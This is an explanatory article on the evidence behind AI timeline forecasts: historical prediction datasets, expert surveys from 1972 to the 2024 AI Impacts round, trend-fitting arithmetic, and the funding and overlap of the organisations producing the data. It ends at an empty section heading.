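# Measuring AI progress: the surveys, trend data and historical studies behind AI timelines

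## What is measured, and who measures it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over years, because no one knows enough to name a single date. Governments, companies and grant-makers consult timelines when they decide how soon to prepare for machines that could do most human work. Much of the data behind the forecasts comes from a few small organisations, the first founded in 2014. They have collected old predictions, surveyed researchers, and tracked the resources AI systems use and what the systems can do.

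All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe the arrival of such machines before it happens, and there is no earlier arrival from which to take a frequency. Katja Grace made the case for collecting data anyway in *The AI Impacts Blog* (2015), the founding post of AI Impacts, the oldest of these organisations. She argued that the details of the arrival matter ("Seven years to prepare is very different from seventy years to prepare") and that existing data can improve guesses about them. Her method was to break a large question into smaller ones. Whether AI will pass the human level in a jump or by increments depends partly on whether AI software often jumps, which depends partly on when any technology jumps, which leads to the question of why explosives jumped with nuclear weapons. Historians have records about explosives, but applying them to AI requires an argument that the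 records do not supply.

### Opinions, inputs and performance

Only measurements of opinion directly address when human-level AI will arrive. They include AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), collections of published predictions, and forecasting websites such as Metaculus. A RAND review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), says that surveys capture what people close to the technology believe and, when repeated, show how those beliefs change. But no respondent has a track record on the arrival of human-level AI, so nobody can check how well calibrated the answers are, and a change of wording can shift them by decades. Forecasting websites need a criterion that a referee can check, which narrows the target. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the websites' dates earlier than those from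 surveys with broader definitions.

The inputs to an AI system are the price of computing, the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and the efficiency of the algorithms. They are measured in physical units and dollars, and some of the data series are long and regular. But they have no direct link to capability, and two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do. To predict a date from training compute, a forecaster has to add an assumption, for example about how much computing a human brain performs. Developers also keep many of the figures private, so outsiders often have to estimate them.

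Performance is how well AI systems do on tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A newer measure, the time horizon, expresses how long a task AI can complete in terms of the time it would take a skilled person. Both are attempts to measure capability itself. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, which means the best systems score too high for the test to tell them apart. Test questions also leak into training data, and success on a tidy task may not carry over to ordinary work. No benchmark has a score that everyone accepts as the point where the economy changes.

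### How to read a trend

Many of these quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each year. On an ordinary chart such growth hugs the floor and then shoots upward, and the eye cannot tell a steady rate from an accelerating one. A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every d days follows

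y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ y = log₁₀ y₀ + (0.301/d) × t

where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. This is a straight line, and its slope gives the growth rate. To fit it, an analyst takes the logarithm of every data point and finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Because distances on this scale are ratios, a model at double the trend counts for as much as one at half.

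A quantity that rises a thousandfold in six years grows by three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a slope of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The yearly factor is 10^0.5, about 3.2, and the doubling time is 0.301/0.5, or about 0.6 years (220 days). A doubling time of d days corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(365/d).

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Time to grow tenfold |
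|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 17x | about 5,000x | 296 days |
| 207 days | about 3.4x | about 39x | 688 days |
| 1 year | 2x | 8x | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | about 1.4x | about 2.8x | 6.6 years |

Doubling times of 89 and 207 days may not sound far apart. Three years of extrapolation puts a factor of about 130 between them.

The same arithmetic turns a trend into a date. Growth by a factor k takes d × log₂ k days, so a hundredfold rise takes 1,375 days at the slower of those two rates and 591 at the faster, a difference of more than two years. If the forecaster has misjudged the threshold and the rise needed is a thousandfold, that adds 688 days at the slower rate and 296 at the faster. The date depends heavily on the slope, but a large error in the threshold moves it less than one might expect, especially when growth is fast.

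However, when a trend is fitted to a dozen or so data points, starting the fit two years later can change the doubling time substantially. The fit alone also gives no reason to expect the trend to continue; that requires knowledge of what drives the growth. Some quantities cannot follow a straight line indefinitely. Test scores, for example, cannot exceed 100%, so analysts usually fit them with an S-shaped curve.

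### What the forecasts are about

Three terms dominate the literature, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and note that modellers often define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition concerns effects, a very capable system that sat unused in a laboratory would not meet it.

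AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone deploys them. It asks separately about full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The forecasts for the two differ widely, even though an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. In the latest round, run in December 2024, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

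Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI more loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. It is small and therefore weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. A researcher could also give that answer and still expect HLMI in the 2040s, because HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines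 to be cheaper than people as well.

Surveys sometimes use the same label for different definitions. In an earlier survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a far lower bar than AI Impacts' "every task" and "better and more cheaply". Sarma and colleagues confuse the two definitions. They give the correct wording in their summary, but attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to AI Impacts' numbers in a later chapter. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the text. AI Impacts has been more careful. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it declined to compare its results directly with much of a 2019 follow-up survey by other researchers, who had reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI.

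Sarma and colleagues separate three successive events. A capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then it is widely deployed, and then productivity or employment measurably changes. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may be a poor guide for software. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

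### The organisations behind the numbers

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the AI Impacts wiki. Grace was then a part-time researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI, and Christiano was a frequent collaborator. The two had already built a website of forecasting material. A donor gave MIRI money to improve it, and the old content moved to a sturdier platform in January 2015, according to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015). Grace described the result as a brief "encyclopedia of semi-original AI forecasting research", whose pages the project would keep revising as new evidence came in.

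AI Impacts was a very small operation. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The second grant was part of a programme that Elon Musk funded. With so little staff, the project also offered $50 to $500 to anyone who could supply a good historical example of a sudden technological jump (Hsu, 2015, *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*).

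Larger sums came later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $450,000 by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. Open Philanthropy recommended $364,893 in June 2022 and, in 2023, $620,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists a further $345,000 for the survey alone.

The survey is now the main part of the project. Grace has led all four rounds, and she recalls in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the first was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The encyclopedia has not been kept as up to date. AI Impacts states that most of its work from before 2023 is in its wiki, and some pages on the old site are marked as out of date. The wiki's entry on the organisation, last modified in October 2023, names four full-time staff; AI Impacts now lists all four as past contributors, and its present team is Grace and two people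 in support roles. The date at the foot of a wiki page is therefore worth checking before using a figure from it. AI Impacts' funding page still asks for help to cover 2023. The survey results are also slow to appear. AI Impacts published the December 2024 round in September 2026, when, as Portfolio points out, the answers were more than 18 months old.

Epoch AI now does much of the tracking of inputs. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models, and became an organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute. It now keeps databases of models, chips and data centres, runs its own tests of new models, and combines benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its budget is far larger than that of AI Impacts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly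 Open Philanthropy) that total about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

Epoch AI also does paid work for companies whose products it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says it prefers partners who leave it full editorial independence. In one case, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and was for a time the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* acknowledges that this access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models and that Epoch AI made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding.

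METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the source of the time-horizon data, is funded by donations. Its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) earmarked the money for testing whether frontier systems can act as autonomous agents. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept model access and a significant amount of free usage from AI companies, and could hardly make its measurements without them.

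The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to elicit opinions well. Its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is known for research on superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions. In its founding announcement, the institute said it would study problems that ordinary forecasting contests avoid, such as very unlikely events and questions nobody can settle for decades. Its first large project brought together over 200 domain experts and skilled forecasters to debate threats to humanity over the next century. It has since set up a standing panel of experts on AI.

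Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. Here it does so only somewhat, because the methods are not very independent. Researchers who answer surveys have seen the compute charts and the benchmark scores. The organisations that produce the data also share people and funders. Tegan McCaslin contributed to AI Impacts before joining the core team of the Forecasting Research Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known compute model of AI timelines, now works at METR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported AI Impacts and Epoch AI and recommended grants to METR. A mistaken assumption shared by these people could affect several of the data series at once, and agreement between the series would not reveal it.

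## Collected predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that machines would pass his conversational test 30% of the time by 2000. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have published dates for human-level AI ever since. AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Most of the analysis, however, concerns a much smaller collection that predates AI Impacts and was commissioned by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for it and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline.

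### Armstrong and Sotala's analysis

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed those 95 predictions. The predictions took very different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year in which the predictor expected human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year itself if the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability. If the predictor gave only a date for superintelligence or for slightly subhuman AI, he used that date. Vague phrases required judgement. For example, a prediction made in 2000 that AI would come "within thirty years" may have meant 2030, or a range with its midpoint in 2015.

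The predictions varied widely, with experts often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had given similar timeframes to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not detectably improve predictions, and that current predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

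They had expected this from research on expertise, which finds that experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. People predicting human-level AI get no such feedback, because it has never existed. Many of them had also argued that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its operations per second, but had not shown that this would be enough without new ideas.

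The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out that the published spreadsheet did not record whether each predictor was an expert. It labeled 62 predictions as relying on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert intuition, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. The comparison treated these as the expert predictions. An AI researcher who argued from a model of hardware progress therefore counted as a non-expert, and a writer who deferred to researchers could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and at least three others appeared in both groups.

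Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. He argued that the broader conclusion still holds, because experts disagree with one another, many of their predictions have failed, and research on expertise gives little reason to expect them to be skilled at such predictions. That seems right, though it is a weaker claim than the original. The cluster also remains, since 34 of the 95 predictions in the two groups combined (36%) fall in the 16-to-25-year range, and the faulty label doesn't affect that total.

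### What AI Impacts changed and found

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection and contains 65 predictions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and survey results listed as if they were one person's prediction. It also added a few predictions that were missing from the original.

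AI Impacts replaced Armstrong's single year with two dates: the latest year by which a statement implies that AI is still less likely than not, and the earliest year by which it implies that AI is more likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first date, while "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives both. The change avoids a problem with the midpoint rule, under which "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be recorded fifty years apart although the speakers probably mean much the same. But under the new rule, a person who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, and someone who expects AI by 2020 but is asked only about 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060. The recorded dates are therefore somewhat later than the dates at which these people would have put the odds at even.

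The median "less likely than not" date is 2033, and the median "more likely than not" date is 2037. Armstrong's coding gives a median of 2030 both before and after the cleaning. So the choice of coding rule moves the median by three to seven years, which is small compared with the disagreement among the predictors. The means are useless because a few extreme outliers dominate them.

The groups differ more. AI Impacts sorted people into four groups by their apparent field, separating AGI researchers from other AI researchers. Armstrong then recounted the distances for the same groups, and Grace published that analysis with her correction.

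| Group | Median date in predictions since 2000 | Number of those predictions | Share of all the group's predictions 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 13 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 16 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 6 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 6 | 13% | 50% |

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the most striking result, but it is based on only 29 people. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured the range of 10 to 25 years, but he called the data "incredibly sparse". The 54% figure, for example, represents seven of 13 people.

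AI Impacts also compared predictions from before 2000 with later ones and found that people in both periods predicted AI about equally far in the future. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until AI was only 0.13. The exception was six predictions from before 1980, all of which put AI less than the overall median of 30 years away. If each prediction independently had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would do so is 1.6%. This would be weaker evidence of a real difference if someone had picked out the six after looking at the chart.

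### Why a constant gap is weak evidence

AI Impacts found a slightly positive correlation between the year a prediction was made and how many years away it placed human-level AI. If forecasters had good evidence for a particular arrival date, the correlation would be strongly negative, because the predicted wait would shrink by a year every year. For example, if the evidence pointed to 2040, forecasters would have put human-level AI 60 years away in 1980 and 30 years away in 2010.

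How much a forecast of "twenty years" tells us depends on how much more likely forecasters are to make it when human-level AI is twenty years away than when it is sixty years away. Forecasters said "twenty years" in both 1965 and 2005, when human-level AI was forty years closer. If they are about equally likely to say it at both distances, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and another such forecast should hardly change anyone's estimate.

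A constant gap between the date of a forecast and the predicted arrival of human-level AI is not evidence that AI is far away, either. A forecaster who thinks that each year brings a 3.4% chance of success will put the median about twenty years ahead, and can consistently say the same the next year if nothing has happened. But the forecast then depends entirely on the 3.4%, and the forecaster still has to explain where that number came from.

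Nearly two-thirds of the predictions in the original collection put human-level AI less than 16 or more than 25 years away, so the data do not show that everyone always says twenty years. Most of the predictions in AI Impacts' version were made within twenty years of one another, which makes them a poor test of whether the predicted gap has stayed constant since the 1950s.

### The Maes-Garreau law

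Researchers may favor a date about twenty years away because it makes their work sound relevant and their careers will be over before anyone can check. Another possible explanation is that people predict an exciting technology will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated this as the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. He had heard that Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind into a computer. She had reportedly found that each predictor's date fell around their own seventieth birthday, but nobody kept her data.

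Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts instead correlated predictors' ages with the number of years they predicted until AI. If the law held exactly and everyone expected to live to 80, a 30-year-old would predict AI in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the predictions.

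AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. It may still hold for uploading, which might save the predictor from death, as human-level AI would not do directly. AI Impacts also treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking in general has little influence on AI predictions. The result is some evidence for this, but people can wish for AI for reasons other than survival, such as funding or the success of their own research, and testing for a correlation with age would not detect the influence of those wishes.

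### Who publishes a date

AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons to think that published predictions of human-level AI are earlier than the opinions of the people who could have published one. One reason is that a person who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it, and an easier time finding a publisher, than a person who expects it in 150 years.

The way people collect predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts has tried to correct such cases, but a subtler form of this bias is hard to remove. As an example, AI Impacts imagines ten writers who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050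 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The median of all ten predictions is around 2050, but the median of the five recorded ones falls in the 2020s.

AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing the public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people, who had less choice about whether to speak. The survey medians were later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. The other three fell within the range of the comparable statements. AI Impacts puts the difference at about a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another. Both figures are rough guesses because the groups were small and loosely matched.

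Optimists may also be more likely to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think AI is feasible soon are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the most optimistic of them go into AGI. This would explain why AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, who give earlier dates than outsiders. But the same pattern would appear if people closer to the work knew more. AI Impacts concedes that it cannot rule this out, and treats the gaps between the groups as roughly the largest bias that selection could cause. The gap is two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

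### Surveys before 2016

Surveys at least get answers from people who would not have volunteered a date for human-level AI. But before AI Impacts ran its first large survey of AI researchers in 2016, most surveys were small and went to audiences with a special interest in the question. MIRI judged that most of them had strong sampling bias.

The earliest poll is from 1972 and was reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at the adult human level. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said almost nothing about the method and may not have run the poll himself. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the answers: nobody chose 5 years, 1 chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50, and 25 chose more than 50. They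 label these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62 and are almost certainly numbers of people.

The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022, so only the 25 people who answered "more than 50" can still be right. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, used the median as evidence against the popular claim that AI researchers have predicted AI in twenty years ever since the field began. It was longer than the median in almost all the later surveys she knew of, and the MIRI collection held only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Because the options were widely spaced, some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50. Even so, the poll is better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought in the early 1970s than a handful of quotable statements.

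Predictions vary greatly with who is asked. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never. Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who aim directly at general AI, for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). The median estimates gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The two results are not strictly comparable, because simulating every aspect of intelligence is much harder than passing the test. It is also unclear which version of the test the second group had in mind. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some participants asked about this, and the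 organisers told them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one.

Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these expert surveys in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. The question used their weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most human professions.

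| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median was as early as 2040 largely because AGI researchers supplied 42% of the replies. The median for each of the other groups was 2048 or 2050. Because everyone answered the same question, the survey allows a cleaner comparison between AGI researchers and others than the published predictions do. The AGI group's median was ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors, a little over half the gap in the MIRI collection. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists 2040 for the most cited authors too, but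 that row repeats the figures for all four groups combined.

More than two-thirds of those invited did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To check whether sceptics had been less likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 of the non-respondents, urging them to answer, and received three more replies. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but three replies are too few to be conclusive, and the people most hostile to the question are probably the least likely to answer a second request.

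## The survey of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Two-thirds of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from people at conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI. AI Impacts' ESPAI surveys a much broader group, researchers who have published at the leading machine-learning venues. Few specialise in forecasting AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. AI Impacts asked researchers almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, which makes the survey the best record of how the field's expectations have changed.

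### How the survey works

The survey team takes names from published author lists, so nobody has to judge who counts as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 the lists came from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2022 the team wrote to only a random half of the authors because it split the addresses with another survey. Since 2023 the lists have also covered the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. For the 2023 round the team collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and wrote to each person individually. About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

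The survey invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, because people's opinions about human extinction might have affected whether they replied if they had known to expect questions about it. The team also pays respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

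Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the survey, which is too short for all the questions, so software assigns each person a random subset. Most questions reach between 5% and 50% of respondents, and none of the dates comes from all 2,778 people. In 2023 the HLMI date came from 1,714 answers, the date for full automation of labour from 774, and the date for each task from about 250. Some critics took the smaller counts to mean that respondents had skipped questions they disliked. AI Impacts replies that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

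Before adding a question, the team watches test respondents think aloud as they answer it. After that it changes the wording as little as possible, so that the rounds stay comparable. Some respondents give probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, which are 10, 20 and 50 for most milestones but 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. The difference comes from a mistake in an earlier round, which Grace and colleagues chose to keep for consistency.

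### The wording of the questions

For the HLMI question, respondents estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They are told to disregard "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". They are also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so they do not have to estimate the chance of a world war.

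Other respondents get the question about full automation of labour, which applies the same test of quality and cost to whole occupations. The instructions about juries and feasibility are the same, but respondents first answer questions about individual occupations. They give dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable and give a date for that. They then answer the question about full automation. This version does not include the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed.

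The test for individual tasks is looser. A task counts as feasible if a top laboratory with ample money and computing could get AI to do it within a year, even if no laboratory would bother. A task can therefore become feasible before any AI system has performed it, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove a forecast wrong. The test also leaves out cost, which is part of the definitions of both HLMI and full automation.

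For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance that the milestone has arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimate the chance that it will arrive within each of three fixed periods. The team fits a curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, and it depends a good deal on the form of the question and the method of averaging.

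### The dates in four rounds

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation of labour | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio. Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, the figure AI Impacts first reported, while Grace and colleagues give 2060.

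The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, with the expected wait falling by seven years over those six years. Forecasters with good evidence for a particular date would produce roughly this pattern, unlike the constant gap in the older collections of predictions. But in the next survey, fourteen months later, the date was 13 years earlier. If the 2016 and 2022 forecasts had agreed because of solid evidence about the 2060s, the date should not have changed so much so soon.

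The obvious explanation is what happened between the two rounds. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters warned of the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers may have learned something about the technology or been influenced by the general mood, and the timing is consistent with both. Random variation between samples is a less likely explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who had named years for given probabilities, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme values. The p-value was 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for full automation. The four new venues don't explain the change either, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

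The HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, by 1, 13 and 5 years. Forecasters who take all the available evidence into account should be about as likely to revise in one direction as in the other, so a long run of revisions to earlier dates would suggest that researchers keep underestimating progress. Three revisions are too few to prove much, however. The date for full automation first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier.

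Respondents in the 2022 round gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, and those in the 2023 round gave the same chance by 2027, four years after the survey. In 2023 the 10% date for full automation was 2037, ten years after the one for HLMI, while the 50% dates were 69 years apart. Respondents in 2016 had thought early full automation less likely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These round numbers suggest that respondents meant "a very long time" rather than a specific estimate.

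Individual forecasts also varied widely around the averages. The 2023 sample was nearly four times as large as the 2022 sample, so the team could estimate the average forecast more precisely, but individual researchers disagreed no less than before. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had taken theirs in North America.

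### Single tasks and occupations

The 2023 round asked about 39 tasks, and each respondent gave dates for four of them. For 33 of the 39, the combined forecast put the chance of feasibility within ten years at 50% or more. The list covers very different kinds of work:

- building a complete payment-processing website from scratch
- writing a new song that listeners could not tell from a real one by a star such as Taylor Swift
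- fine-tuning an open-source language model without human help
- folding laundry
- beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, which tests how quickly a system learns

Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of building the website and doing the fine-tuning by 2028. They expected mathematics to take much longer. In the combined forecasts, AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. The mathematics forecast soon looked doubtful, because Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, nine months after the survey closed.

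The 2022 survey also included 32 of the tasks. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI. The difference is partly because a forecast of a few years has little room to shrink, but the 11 later forecasts show that the new optimism about HLMI did not extend to every task.

Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 answers and found that 15 had moved later and only three earlier. Oddly, the forecast for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier over the same seven years.

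If each task were equally likely to move earlier or later, independently of the others, 15 or more of the 18 would move later by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The true figure is higher because the tasks are not independent: a cautious group of respondents would push many of them later at once. Still, the pattern needs an explanation, and Grace and colleagues do not offer one.

Arithmetic may explain much of why the predicted dates for some tasks moved later. Suppose researchers thought a task was eight years away in 2016 and five years away in 2023. The wait is shorter, but the predicted date has moved from 2024 to 2028. The date stays the same only if the wait shrinks by a full year every year. A task that the 2016 respondents expected within five years could only move later by 2023, because respondents say how many years remain and cannot choose a date in the past. The team kept all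 the 2016 tasks in the survey, including any that it believed machines had already mastered. The predicted date for HLMI, which was 45 years away, could move earlier or later.

But arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain this, because the occupations show a similar pattern. The dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson were all later in 2023 than in 2016, and nobody had automated any of these jobs in the meantime. Only the date for AI researcher moved earlier. Perhaps researchers had lost some confidence in machines that must move around in the world and deal with customers, and gained confidence in machines that work with text and code, but four occupations are limited evidence for this.

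The two shifts are at least logically compatible. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the hardest tasks. An easy task can slip from 2024 to 2028 without affecting a forecast for the 2040s.

A separate 2019 survey of new respondents and some from 2016 found the opposite movement for single tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. Only three years had gone by, so fewer of the dates forecast in 2016 had already passed. The changes in wording that made AI Impacts wary of comparing the two surveys may also have contributed.

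### Whether progress is speeding up

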